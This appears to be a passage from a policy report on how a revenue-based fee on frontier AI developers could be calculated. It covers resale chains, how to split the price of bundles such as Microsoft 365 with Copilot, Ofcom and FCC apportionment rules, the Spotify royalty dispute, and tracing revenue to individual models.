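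If the deduction covered all computing costs, developers could use it to avoid most of the fee. Anthropic's computing costs would have reduced its fee base to zero in the first half of 2025 if it had bought at least half of its computing from liable firms. Those costs were still 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). As with the EU's profit cap, a developer could reduce its fee by spending more on training.

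Limiting the deduction to the costs of particular sales would prevent this, but would require separating the servers used to answer customers from those used to train models. The deduction would also favour some suppliers over others. A developer could deduct $1 billion spent on Google's servers, but not $1 billion spent with a cloud company that trains no models and therefore owes no fee.

### The Universal Service Fund's reseller rule

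Since the 1990s, telecommunications companies have contributed a percentage of their interstate and international revenue from end users to the US Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet access. The Federal Communications Commission, which oversees the fund, chose end-user revenue partly to avoid charging twice for a service that one company buys from another and resells.

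A wholesaler can leave a sale out of its contribution base if it reasonably expects the reseller to contribute on the resold service. It usually shows this with an annual certificate from the reseller. Without a certificate or other reliable evidence, the wholesaler may itself have to contribute on the sale. Resellers that would owe less than $10,000 a year are generally exempt, and wholesalers must treat them as end users, so sales to them still count at the wholesale price.

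Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would leave out the $20 it receives from Microsoft, and Microsoft would pay the fee on the customer's $100. Anthropic itself sells to the end customer, so it would pay the fee on $100, and the $50 that Google receives from Anthropic would be exempt. The paperwork should be manageable because few companies resell frontier models on a large scale, and each developer would need only a handful of certificates.

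The rule suits telephone service better than AI because most telecommunications resellers contribute to the fund, whereas New York charges only large frontier developers. If the cloud company had trained no frontier model, it would owe nothing, and the fee would apply to OpenAI's $20 wholesale sale but not to the remaining $80. If the cloud company were liable, it would owe the whole fee on OpenAI's model, even though the regulator supervises OpenAI for that model.

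The next table applies each rule to the same two sales, assuming that all four companies are liable.

| Rule | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own accounts | $100 | $50 | $20 | $100 | $270 |
| Customer's price, charged to the developer | $100 | nothing | $100 | nothing | $200 |
| Deduct payments to other liable firms | $50 | $50 | $20 | $80 | $200 |
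| Exempt sales to other liable firms | $100 | nothing | nothing | $100 | $200 |

Charging the developer on the customer's price best suits a fee that pays for supervising developers. It is the only rule in the table that treats Anthropic and OpenAI alike, and it still works when the reseller isn't liable. A regulator could ask cloud companies for their yearly sales of each developer's models and compare those totals with the developers' own figures.

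The rule also needs to define which customer's price counts. If a software firm buys $30 of tokens through Amazon and uses them in a product it sells for $100, the fee should apply to the $30, because the rest pays for the firm's own work. Separating the two amounts is straightforward when the tokens have their own invoice, but not when a company sells its own model and software for a single price.

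## Splitting the price of a bundle that includes AI

Microsoft sells Word, Excel and its AI assistant, Copilot, in one subscription at one price. A cloud customer might promise to spend $10 million a year on whatever mix of storage, servers and AI models it needs. People who search with Google pay nothing, while advertisers pay for space on a page that Gemini partly wrote. If a fee applies only to AI revenue, someone has to decide how much of each payment was for AI. The accounts don't show that amount when the customer never paid for the AI separately, so the firm has to apportion the payment using some measure of what the AI contributed. Different measures can give very different results.

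### Microsoft 365 with and without Copilot

Microsoft's home subscriptions in Australia are a useful test because the company sold the same software with and without AI at the same time. On 31 October 2024, it added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans there and raised the yearly price of Personal from A$109 to A$159 and of Family from A$139 to A$179. Subscribers could keep their old features at the old price by switching to Classic plans. These details come from *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, in which the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, announced that it was suing Microsoft.

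The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft told them about the higher price in two emails and a blog post that didn't mention Classic, which appeared only after a subscriber had clicked "Cancel subscription". The ACCC asked the Federal Court for penalties and for redress for customers. Microsoft then offered refunds to subscribers who switched to Classic (iTnews, *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*). The UK's competition regulator opened an investigation into similar conduct (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). In November 2026, the Federal Court rejected one man's claim against Microsoft about three emails, which was separate from the ACCC's case (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*).

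The allegation matters for apportionment too. If most subscribers didn't know they could pay A$109, their payment of A$159 is weak evidence that they thought Copilot was worth the extra A$50.

### Dividing the A$159

The simplest method uses the two prices directly:

AI revenue = price with AI − price without AI

Copilot's part is A$50 of the Personal price, or 31%, and A$40 of the Family price, or 22%. The results differ even though both plans include Copilot for only one person, since Microsoft limits it to the owner of a Family plan. The method also depends on a price that Microsoft controls. If Microsoft raised the price of Classic to A$149, Copilot's part of the Personal price would fall to A$10, even though most subscribers would pay the same.

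If a firm sells only the version with AI, the regulator has to compare prices before and after the firm added the AI, but prices also rise for other reasons. Microsoft, for example, wrote in a blog post that its price increase reflected value it had added "over the past decade", when Copilot was only a year old.

Accountants usually divide a contract by relative standalone selling price, the price at which a firm sells, or would sell, each part by itself:

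AI revenue = bundle price × AI's standalone price ÷ total of all the parts' standalone prices

Suppose Copilot's standalone price is A$120 a year, a made-up figure because Microsoft didn't sell this version of Copilot alone. The office software's standalone price is A$109, so the parts would cost A$229 separately, and Copilot gets 120/229 of the A$159 bundle price, or A$83.32. In the United States, Microsoft sold a more generous version, Copilot Pro, for US$20 a month, while the whole Personal plan with the limited Copilot cost US$9.99 a month. A firm without a real standalone price has to estimate one, and a fee on AI revenue gives it a reason to estimate low.

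These two methods give very different results for Google's office software. In January 2025 Google included Gemini in its business plans and raised the price of the Business Standard plan from $12 to $14 per user a month. Gemini had previously cost $20 extra. Gemini's share of the $14 is $2 if measured by the price increase, but $8.75 if the $14 is split in proportion to the old standalone prices. If few customers had been willing to pay the $20, that price overstates what Gemini was worth to the rest.

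The methods differ in how they divide the bundle discount between the AI and the other software. In the Microsoft example, the parts cost A$229 separately and A$159 together, a discount of A$70. The price-difference method takes the full A$70 off Copilot's price, leaving A$50. The standalone method spreads the discount in proportion to the separate prices, leaving A$83.32 for Copilot. If the whole discount were applied to the office software, Copilot would keep its full A$120.

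Another approach is to measure what people use:

AI revenue = bundle price × AI's share of total use

If subscribers spend 8% of their time in the software using Copilot, its share of the price is A$12.72. If the firm instead counts documents, and Copilot helped with 20% of them, its share is A$31.80. Time is a poor measure because Copilot is meant to save time. It might take ten seconds to draft a letter that takes half an hour by hand, and a faster version would be assigned a smaller share.

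A firm could also use its costs:

AI revenue = bundle price × cost of AI ÷ total cost of the bundle

Suppose Microsoft spends A$12 a year running Copilot for an average subscriber and A$18 on everything else. Copilot's share is 40%, or A$63.60. If Microsoft then halves Copilot's running cost, the share drops to 25%, or A$39.75, although subscribers get the same assistant at the same price. The firm must also decide whether to count the cost of training the model and, if so, how to divide it among the products that use the model.

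The last method is a counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI:

AI revenue = revenue earned − revenue the firm would have earned without AI

Suppose 100 subscribers pay A$159 each, or A$15,900 in total. If 96 of them would have subscribed at A$109 without Copilot and four would have gone elsewhere, Microsoft would have earned A$10,464 without it. Copilot therefore brought in A$5,436, or A$54.36 per subscriber, which is more than the A$50 price difference. The amount can also be less than A$50. If nobody joined for Copilot and the higher price drove away five people, Microsoft would otherwise have had 105 subscribers at A$109, so Copilot brought in only A$44.55 per remaining subscriber.

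This test comes closest of the five to measuring what people mean by revenue that AI brought in, but nobody can observe what the firm would have earned without the AI. The firm would need an experiment or a survey to estimate it. The amounts assigned to each part can also add up to more than the price of the bundle. If every subscriber would cancel without Word and Excel, the test assigns the full A$159 to the office software as well as A$54.36 to Copilot.

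| Method | Figures used | Copilot's part of A$159 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage, measured by time | 8% of time (assumed) | A$12.72 | 8% |
| Price difference | A$159 and A$109 (actual) | A$50.00 | 31% |
| Counterfactual | 4 in 100 would have gone elsewhere (assumed) | A$54.36 | 34% |
| Cost | A$12 of A$30 (assumed) | A$63.60 | 40% |
| Relative standalone selling price | A$120 (assumed) and A$109 (actual) | A$83.32 | 52% |

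The highest answer is more than six times the lowest. Other assumptions would change the order, but a firm free to choose both the method and the assumptions could defend almost any share from a tenth to a half. Australian prices include a 10% sales tax, which a regulator would normally leave out of revenue. Leaving it out lowers every amount in the table by one eleventh but doesn't change the shares.

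### Ofcom's rules for apportionment

Ofcom faced the same problem with services that mix regulated content with other things. The regulations set only the "just and reasonable" standard for mixed revenue, so Ofcom explained how to meet it in its *Guidance on qualifying worldwide revenue* (2025).

The provider first sorts each type of revenue into one of three groups: wholly connected with the relevant parts, partly connected, or not connected. Apportionment is needed only for the partly connected group. A minister told Parliament that apportionment is for cases where direct attribution isn't possible (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 8th September 2025*, 2025). Under the same approach, an AI developer that sold its chatbot and its office software separately couldn't pool the revenue from both and then split it according to time spent.

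Ofcom's counterfactual test helps with this sorting. It treats revenue as connected if the company would not have earned it without the relevant parts. If only some of the revenue is connected, the provider still has to find a just and reasonable split, which keeps the parts from adding up to more than the whole. A provider that leaves out a significant revenue stream should be ready to justify the omission.

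In its October 2024 consultation, *Online safety fees and penalties*, Ofcom expects the amount of revenue attributed to a regulated service to reasonably reflect that service's "relative contribution" to the total. It gives the example of a music service whose subscribers can also discuss music in a chat service, where only the chat is regulated. The company knows how much time users spend in the chat, how much of its advertising revenue comes from there, and how much of its operating cost goes on maintaining it.

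Ofcom thought the company could reasonably split the subscription revenue by time or by advertising revenue, which can indicate the chat's relative value. It thought cost might not be appropriate, since the cost of maintaining the chat may have little to do with why people subscribe. The example has no figures, but suppose subscriptions bring in £100 million, and the chat accounts for 10% of time, 4% of advertising revenue and 1% of cost. The company could report either £10 million or £4 million and be within the guidance, while £1 million would be hard to defend.

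A cost-based split could have the opposite bias for an AI bundle, because a chat feature is cheap to maintain, whereas an AI model needs expensive computing each time someone uses it. A developer might then prefer to split by time, and a regulator that had copied Ofcom's order of preference would have trouble objecting.

Ofcom adopted its final guidance on 21 November 2025. It has six principles, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted guidance on qualifying worldwide revenue*. The consultancy Deloitte (2025) explained them when they were in draft. The right-hand column applies them to AI.

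| Principle | What a provider should do | What it could mean for an AI bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Consider every revenue stream | Include business plans and advertising as well as consumer subscriptions |
| Accuracy | Avoid material errors in the data and the calculation | Use the prices customers paid after discounts, where these differ from list prices |
| Causality | Apportion by relative contribution to the revenue | Prefer evidence of why customers pay |
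| Objectivity | Use all relevant data, and avoid assumptions that unjustly benefit the provider | Don't ignore a known price difference because time gives a lower figure |
| Consistency | Use consistent methods across services, and change them between years only for good reason | Don't split one plan by time and a similar one by cost |
| Transparency | Show enough for Ofcom to understand and verify the result | Disclose the assumed standalone price and its basis |

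Deloitte notes that Ofcom doesn't rank these principles, so a company has to balance them itself. For Copilot, causality seems to favour the price difference or the counterfactual, while accuracy favours the price difference because both prices are known.

The draft guidance also grouped the methods into four families, broadly in order of suitability: usage, advertising, cost, and the provider's existing apportionments. The music example covers the first three. An existing apportionment might be a split used in the provider's internal accounts. Reusing it takes little work, but the provider may have designed it for another purpose, such as setting managers' bonuses. A provider can depart from the order if another method suits its business better. The final guidance describes its list of methods as non-exhaustive, so a provider could still argue for using a price difference, which is in none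 of the four families.

Providers are expected to explain why they chose a method over the others they considered. If a provider fails to report its QWR, or Ofcom disagrees with the figure, Ofcom determines the amount itself. The draft guidance included two ways to do this, according to Pinsent Masons' *Online Safety Act fees and penalties to set by reference to revenue* (2025). Ofcom could use the revenue of comparable standalone services, or it could estimate the cost of providing the relevant parts and add a commercial return. If Copilot costs A$12 a year to run and the return is 20%, the second method gives A$14.40, far below the A$63.60 from the cost-based split. The split gives more because it assigns Copilot a share of the large profit on office software, rather than only a normal profit of its own.

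### Cloud contracts with a committed spend

A cloud bill usually lists model access on its own line, so the regulator can see what the customer used. The discount is harder to allocate because the customer negotiates it for the whole account, in return for a minimum spending commitment.

Suppose a customer uses $10 million of storage and servers and $2.5 million of AI models at list prices. It has a 20% discount on the total and pays $10 million. If the cloud company spreads the discount evenly, the AI revenue is $2 million:

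AI revenue = amount paid × list price of AI used ÷ list price of everything used

If the company takes the whole $2.5 million discount off the models, the AI revenue is zero. If it takes the discount off storage and servers, the AI revenue is $2.5 million. The customer pays the same total in every case and may not care which lines the company discounts.

If a developer pays a fee on the customer's price, how Amazon allocates a discount would also change Anthropic's fee. A cloud company that trains its own models could lower its fee base by putting most of the discount on those models and little on a rival's. Spreading the discount evenly is a sensible default. The regulator could allow an exception where the contract specifies a discount for one product, since the customer has then agreed to that price.

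Customers may also use less than they have committed to buy. Suppose the same customer commits to $10 million but uses only $8 million after discounts, including $2 million of models. AI revenue is $2 million if the regulator leaves out the $2 million that the customer paid but did not use, and $2.5 million if it divides that amount in proportion to use. Including the unused amount seems more consistent, because the customer may have made the commitment partly to get cheaper models, but the regulator mainly needs to choose one rule and apply it to everyone.

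### Free products that earn money from advertising

A free product has no price to divide, so the regulator has to start from what advertisers pay. Suppose 1,000 searches earn Google $40 in advertising, including $15 from the 300 searches that show an answer written by Gemini. A method based on where advertisements appear would attribute the $15 to Gemini, or part of it if the regulator also allowed for the ordinary search results on the same pages.

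A counterfactual estimate of the AI portion could be much lower. Google can hide the AI answers from a random group of users and compare revenue with and without them. If searches earn $40 per thousand with the answers and $39 without them, the answers add $1. If searches earn $41 without them, the answers reduce revenue and the AI portion is zero, even though people read them often.

Short experiments of this kind may miss the main reason for adding the AI. Without AI answers, some Google users might gradually move to a chatbot. Suppose Google would lose 100 of every 1,000 searches over a year. The remaining 900 would earn $35.10 at $39 per thousand, so the answers are worth $4.90. Nobody can directly check how many searches would be lost, and Google would have an incentive to tell the regulator that few users would leave.

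The placement method overstates what AI adds, because most of the $15 would have come in anyway, but an auditor can check it against advertising records. A regulator could use the method but count only a fixed share, such as a third, of the revenue from pages with an AI answer. The share would be arbitrary but far easier to apply than arguing about how many users might have left.

### Safe harbours in the Universal Service Fund

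The US Universal Service Fund has dealt with bundles for decades. Telephone companies contribute to the fund based on their revenue from interstate and international service, which they often sell together with equipment and other services that don't count. They therefore gain by assigning as much of the bundle's price as possible to the parts that don't count.

In 2001 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave companies two safe harbours for splitting the revenue from a bundle. A company can count the telecommunications part at its standalone price, without a discount, or count the entire bundle as telecommunications revenue. It may use another method, but the FCC can then examine in an audit whether that method was reasonable.

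Suppose a company sells interstate telephone service for $40 and internet access for $60, or both for $80. The rate that companies pay has been above 30% in recent years, so the example uses 35%.

| Treatment of the $20 discount | Revenue that counts | Contribution at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| All taken off telephone service | $20 | $7.00 |
| Spread in proportion | $32 | $11.20 |
| None taken off telephone service (safe harbour) | $40 | $14.00 |
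| Whole bundle counted (safe harbour) | $80 | $28.00 |

The company pays twice as much under the first safe harbour as it would if it took the whole discount off telephone service, but it avoids a dispute over the method, and the FCC doesn't have to judge why customers bought the bundle. Counting all of the bundle's revenue costs even more, but it could suit a company whose other products bring in almost nothing.

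For the Microsoft subscription, the first safe harbour would attribute A$120 to Copilot, its assumed standalone price, and the remaining A$39 to the office software. The rule does not work for Google's business plan, because Gemini's old price of $20 was higher than the $14 price of the whole bundle. A regulator would have to cap the AI revenue at $14, which would leave no revenue for email, documents and storage. The rule works best when the discount is modest and many customers pay the standalone price.

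The FCC also uses fixed percentages to separate interstate calls from calls within a state. Mobile companies could treat 15% of their telecommunications revenue as interstate from 1998, 28.5% from 2002 and 37.1% from 2006. The figure for internet telephone services is 64.9%. A company can use its own data or a traffic study instead.

That choice tends to reduce the total. Suppose two mobile companies each have $100 of revenue, of which $20 is interstate for one and $54.20 for the other, an average of 37.1%. The first company uses its own data and reports $20, and the second uses the safe harbour and reports $37.10. Together they report $57.10, which is 23% less than their actual interstate revenue of $74.20. The safe harbour's increases from 15% to 37.1% also suggest that a fixed percentage can go out of date quickly. People's use of AI in office software could change at least as fast as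 their calling habits did.

### How audiobooks lowered Spotify's music royalties

Spotify's dispute with music publishers shows what can happen when a rule spreads the discount in proportion. In the United States, streaming services pay songwriters and publishers a royalty based partly on revenue. For a bundle, only part of the revenue counts:

music revenue = bundle price × music's standalone price ÷ total of the standalone prices

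Spotify added 15 hours of audiobooks a month to its Premium subscription in the US in November 2023. In March 2024, when Premium cost $10.99, it began selling a separate audiobook plan for $9.99 and reporting Premium as a bundle. With $10.99 as the price of the music, the formula assigns music 10.99/20.98 of the subscription, or $5.76. The other $5.23 leaves the royalty base, although the subscriber pays the same as before and may never listen to an audiobook.

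The headline royalty rate for 2024 was 15.2%, which gives $1.67 on the full price and $0.88 on the reduced amount. The actual royalty didn't fall by exactly the same proportion as these figures, because the formula has minimum payments and other components. The trade magazine Billboard estimated that the change would reduce US royalties to songwriters and publishers by about $150 million in its first year. The National Music Publishers' Association later put the first year's loss at $230 million.

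The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects these royalties, sued Spotify in May 2024. It argued that Premium was still essentially a music subscription and that Spotify had relabelled it to pay less. Spotify replied that publishers had agreed to the bundle rule in a 2022 settlement. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in January 2025. Under the royalty rules, a bundle must include another product of more than "token value", and the judge found that 15 hours of audiobooks qualified. In September 2025 she allowed the collective to amend its complaint, so the case resumed.

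An AI developer could do the same. Suppose it sells a chatbot for $20 a month, adds a video-editing program that it also sells separately for $20, and keeps the price at $20. Splitting that price in proportion to the standalone prices would halve its AI revenue to $10 per subscriber. A rule that every part must have more than token value probably wouldn't prevent this, since some people buy the video-editing program on its own for $20.

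The FCC's discount rule would prevent this. The chatbot would count at its full standalone price of $20, so adding the video program would not shrink the fee base. Spotify's music would likewise have counted at $10.99. A developer could try to avoid the rule by no longer selling the chatbot alone, but the regulator could then keep using the last standalone price for a year or two. Basing the split on use would also have helped in Spotify's case, because subscribers who never opened an audiobook would have added nothing to the audiobook share.

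### When a safe harbour is better than an exact method

Whether a more exact method is worth its cost depends mainly on the tariff:

amount at stake = tariff × (highest plausible AI revenue − lowest plausible AI revenue)

If all 2.7 million Australian subscribers in the regulator's case had the Personal plan, Copilot's yearly revenue would be between A$34 million and A$225 million, depending on the method chosen from the earlier table. At a tariff of 0.025%, the middle of the range Ofcom indicated, the fee would be between about A$8,600 and A$56,000. Microsoft and the regulator could easily spend the A$48,000 difference on lawyers and economists. At the 2% rate of the UK's digital services tax, the difference would be A$3.8 million, and at the Universal Service Fund's rates it would be tens of millions.

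For a fee as small as Ofcom's, a fixed percentage is usually the better choice. The regulator might count 30% of the price of any office subscription that includes an AI assistant, which is close to Copilot's 31% share of the Personal plan's price. It could also ignore the smallest cases, since a 0.025% fee on $10 million of AI revenue is $2,500, which hardly justifies a usage study.

A fixed percentage is less suitable for a very large bundle. Suppose a regulator needs $10 million from two firms. One sells $40 billion of office subscriptions that include AI, and the other earns $20 billion from AI alone. If the safe harbour is 10%, the first firm's base is $4 billion and it pays $1.67 million. If the safe harbour is 50%, its base is $20 billion and it pays $5 million. The choice of percentage therefore shifts $3.33 million of the fee between two competitors. For a bundle this large, the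 regulator should review the evidence and agree a split with the firm before the year begins, which it needs to do for only a handful of companies.

The split matters even more if fines are based on the same revenue figure. If the maximum fine is 10% of revenue, the range for Copilot becomes A$3.4 million to A$22.5 million. A regulator could accept the safe harbour for the yearly fee and require a proper calculation only when considering a penalty. Under Australian consumer law, the maximum penalty is normally the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit from the breach. If a court can't determine the benefit, the maximum is the greater of A$50 million and 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

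A safe harbour for AI should also be somewhat higher than the regulator's best estimate of the average. Firms with unusually low AI revenue can then produce evidence for a lower figure, while those with high AI revenue gain less by accepting the safe harbour. The regulator should make each firm use its chosen method for all similar bundles and keep it for several years, because a firm that could switch every year would pick whichever method gave the lowest fee. The regulator should still review the safe-harbour percentage every year or two, and use real prices wherever a firm sells the same product with and without AI to customers who know about both.

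## Tracing revenue to a particular model

A developer that has separated its AI revenue from its other revenue may still have to divide that AI revenue among its models. A regulator would need this split if it charged for each model in proportion to what the model earned, or if the fee applied only to frontier models, because developers usually sell smaller models too. For example, if the fee covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer that earned $5 billion from all its models but $2 billion from those above the threshold would have a fee base of $2 billion.

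A fee that only passes on the cost of testing each model doesn't require tracing revenue to a particular model. If one model takes 600 hours of staff time to test and another takes 200, the regulator can charge three times as much for the longer test, regardless of how much revenue either model brings in.

### Charging the firm or the model

A regulator can also avoid the problem by charging the firm as a whole. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that safety rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. Their proposal concerns regulation rather than fees, but most of their reasons apply to fees too.

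One reason is that training compute, which the state laws use to identify frontier models, is hard to measure. Developers train models partly on text that other models wrote, and they restart training runs that fail. A regulator has to decide whether that extra computing counts. Suppose a developer uses 0.95 × 10^26 operations to train a model that earns $5 billion a year, and another 0.1 × 10^26 to generate some of the training text. The fee base includes all $5 billion if the operations used to generate text count, and none of it otherwise. Two states with similar laws could decide this differently, and a developer would have a reason to keep a profitable model just under the threshold.

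The boundary between one model and the next is also unclear. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an old one (training it further for some purpose) or by combining several. If the fee applied to each model, the regulator would have to decide every time whether the result needed its own revenue account. Training compute also doesn't reliably identify the most capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold.

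A fee on a group's total turnover can fall on business unrelated to AI, but the regulator can limit the fee base to revenue from AI models, or from frontier models alone. Suppose the regulator needs to raise $10 million from two frontier developers, P and Q, which each earn $20 billion from AI models. P sells only AI models and earns 90% of its revenue from frontier models. Q earns 10% of its model revenue from frontier models and belongs to a group with total revenue of $200 billion.

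| Fee base | P pays | Q pays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-group revenue | $0.91m | $9.09m |
| Revenue from all AI models | $5m | $5m |
| Revenue from frontier models | $9m | $1m |

Basing the fee on revenue from all AI models seems the best default. It excludes revenue from Q's other businesses, and nobody has to decide which of Q's models are frontier models. Q could fairly complain that it pays half the cost of supervision when P does most of the frontier business, though the complaint is weaker if Q built its small models with the help of its large ones. A regulator whose statute mentions only frontier models may not have this option, and would have to trace revenue to those models.

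### Tokens sold under a model's name

Revenue from token sales is the easiest to trace, because the customer chooses a model by name and each model has its own price. For example, OpenAI listed three flagship models in its GPT-6 series. The table gives their prices per million tokens and the bill for a customer that sends 10 million tokens to each model and receives 2 million back from each.

| Model | Tokens sent | Tokens received | Customer's bill |
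|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $200 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2 |

If Astra were the only frontier model of the three, the frontier revenue would be $200 of the $242 total, or 83%, although Astra handled a third of the tokens. The developer only needs to add up its invoices to calculate this.

A firm should calculate a model's revenue from the amounts it billed, not by multiplying tokens by one list price. OpenAI charged a tenth of the normal price for text that Astra had recently processed, and twice the normal price for tokens sent in very long requests. Some government customers paid 10% more. A regulator would also need a rule for free tokens, such as those that some subscribers got with promotional credits from OpenAI in October 2026. It could either ignore those tokens or treat them as part of what the subscription paid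 for.

### Subscriptions that use several models

A subscriber pays one price for a service that may use several models, and the name on the screen doesn't always identify them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the "GPT-6" that the company introduced in ChatGPT in October used Sol for most paying customers and Luna for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. A "Pro" option used Astra.

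The model can also change during a conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages in three hours with the earlier GPT-5.5 before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller version. OpenAI can change these arrangements without changing the price. The Decoder reported that OpenAI removed an automatic router, which had sent each question to a suitable model, for free users and $5 subscribers. Their questions then went by default to the fastest and cheapest model in the series, so a fee on frontier revenue could have fallen even though subscribers still paid $5.

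Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and 10% of the tokens go to a frontier model. The simplest method splits the price by tokens and gives the frontier model $2. But if the developer lists the frontier model at ten times the small model's price, a token from one is worth much more than a token from the other. The developer can allow for this by weighting the tokens:

frontier share = frontier tokens × frontier price ÷ (frontier tokens × frontier price + other tokens × other price)

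Of every 100 tokens, the frontier model supplies 10 at a price of 10, worth 100 in total, and the small model supplies 90 at a price of 1, worth 90. The frontier share is 100/190, or about 53%, and the frontier revenue is $10.53. The result depends heavily on the price ratio. Astra's list price was five times Sol's and a hundred times Luna's, so the table includes those ratios. It also includes a split by messages, which assumes that frontier answers are long and make up 2% of messages.

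| Method | Frontier share | Frontier revenue from $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2% | $0.40 |
| Tokens | 10% | $2.00 |
| Tokens weighted by price, ratio 5 | 36% | $7.14 |
| Tokens weighted by price, ratio 10 | 53% | $10.53 |
| Tokens weighted by price, ratio 100 | 92% | $18.35 |

Weighting by price is the most sensible of these, because other customers pay those prices for the same tokens. Counting messages treats a one-line reply and an hour of work as equal. It also misses the level of effort, which subscribers increasingly choose for themselves. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes a slider that sets how much thought ChatGPT puts into an answer. Moving it up makes the same model work longer, which normally uses more tokens but doesn't add a message.

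One weakness of price weights is that the developer sets the prices. If it halved the small model's price, the ratio in the example would rise from 10 to 20 and the frontier share from 53% to 69%, even if subscribers' usage did not change. Developers do sometimes change the prices of some models and not others. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* announced new token prices for the Terra and Luna models from 30 July 2026 but left Sol's unchanged. A regulator could have developers weight each month's tokens by the prices in force that month. A developer that sold many tokens separately would then lose real sales if it distorted a price to reduce its fee.

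A model sold only through subscriptions has no token price, though the developer might still have an internal one. For example, OpenAI publishes usage rates by model for ChatGPT Work and Codex, its services for office tasks and programming, and some of those models aren't available in ordinary chats. If there is no internal price, the regulator could use the price of the most similar model or the cost of computing.

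The developer must also decide whose tokens to count together. Suppose two subscribers each pay $20. One uses $90 worth of frontier tokens at list prices, and the other uses $10 worth of small-model tokens. If the developer pools them, the frontier model gets 90% of $40, or $36. If it splits each subscription separately, the frontier model gets $20. Splitting each subscription is closer to what people paid for, but it requires a calculation for every customer. Doing one calculation for each plan is a reasonable compromise, since heavy users of the largest models tend to buy more expensive plans, such as OpenAI's Pro plans, which cost up to $500 a month.

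The calculation for subscriptions should exclude free users. If they used three times as many tokens as the subscribers in the $20 example, all from the small model, including them would cut the frontier share from 53% to 20%. Any revenue from ads shown to free users should be attributed to the model that answered them.

### Products that use several developers' models

Many companies sell products that use models from more than one developer. A $20-a-month programming tool might send difficult tasks to Claude and routine ones to an OpenAI model. If the tool's maker pays Anthropic $6 and OpenAI $3 for tokens, those payments are the revenue to attribute to each developer, and nobody has to study how customers use the tool.

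This stops working when payments aren't tied to particular uses of the model. OpenAI has begun letting some subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance inside other companies' apps. The app's maker can charge for its own product, but the customer's ChatGPT subscription covers the tokens. Revenue from the model's use in the app is therefore mixed into OpenAI's subscription revenue, and OpenAI might not invoice the app's maker.

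Revenue from Microsoft's Copilot can be difficult to attribute for a similar reason. Microsoft uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If it pays one developer by the token and uses another's model under a general licence, the payments won't reflect how much each model is used. Microsoft could split Copilot's AI revenue between the models in proportion to weighted tokens, as with a subscription, but only Microsoft would know how many tokens each model processed.

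Apple's use of Gemini raises the question of whether it is enough to count the licence fee as the model's revenue. Suppose a phone maker sells $200 billion of phones and pays $1 billion a year to build its voice assistant on another company's model. The revenue traced to the model could be the $1 billion fee or the phone sales that the assistant brought in. If 2% of buyers would have chosen another phone without the assistant, those sales are $4 billion. At a tariff of 0.025%, the developer would owe $250,000 on the fee or $1 million on the sales.

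The licence fee is the better figure, because two companies agreed on it and it appears in both sets of accounts. It can still be too low if the companies have other deals with each other. For example, if the developer pays the phone maker to feature its search engine, they could cut both payments by the same amount, which would shrink the fee base and leave neither company worse off. A regulator should ask about other contracts between the same companies before accepting an unusually small licence fee.

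### Descendants, open models and internal use

Frontier models also contribute to the revenue of other models. A developer might fine-tune one to answer legal questions and sell the result under another name. If the law adds the compute used for fine-tuning to the compute used for the original training, the fine-tuned model also exceeds the threshold, and its revenue counts toward the fee.

Revenue is harder to attribute when a developer uses distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. The small model can be far more useful than you would expect from its own training compute, yet it may fall below the threshold for a frontier model. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion from a frontier model and $4 billion from a small model distilled from it. The frontier revenue is $1 billion if the small model doesn't count and $5 billion if it does. A regulator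 could instead count a fixed share of the small model's revenue, say 30%, which would bring the total to $2.2 billion.

A fixed share is awkward to apply across several generations of models. A model distilled from the small one might count at 30% of 30%, or 9%. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a more distant connection, in which a frontier model discovers a better design and the developer uses it to train a new model with too little computing to cross the threshold. They ask whether the new model should count because of its origin, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. Sales records would make such questions hard to settle. Counting every general-purpose model that a frontier developer sells would be easier, which leads back to charging for all AI models.

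When a different company distils a developer's model, the developer should count only what that company paid for the tokens, because later sales of the distilled model are sales of the other company's product.

Sales of access to open models are often easy to identify, but the developer isn't part of them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues name Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten as companies that focus on selling this access. If a customer spends $100 on tokens from one of them, the bill can show which model was used, but the developer may receive nothing. Charging the developer a fee on that $100 would tax money it never had and couldn't easily measure. Charging the host would extend the fee to companies that train no frontier models. Leaving these sales out is simpler and may forgo little revenue for now, since Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that frontier models earn the vast majority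 of the industry's revenue from token access. A strong open model could change that, and people who run it on their own machines would still generate no sale to charge.

Internal use generates no sale either. A regulator could assign it a value by multiplying the tokens that a developer's own staff use by the list price. Ten trillion tokens at $10 per million would add $100 million to the fee base. But list prices include a profit, and a developer might run its internal models in ways that no customer could buy. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The trading profits are actual income, but they also depend on the firm's other systems, its strategy and its traders. A flat minimum fee for every frontier developer would cover internal use without requiring the regulator to value it.

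### Who holds the usage records

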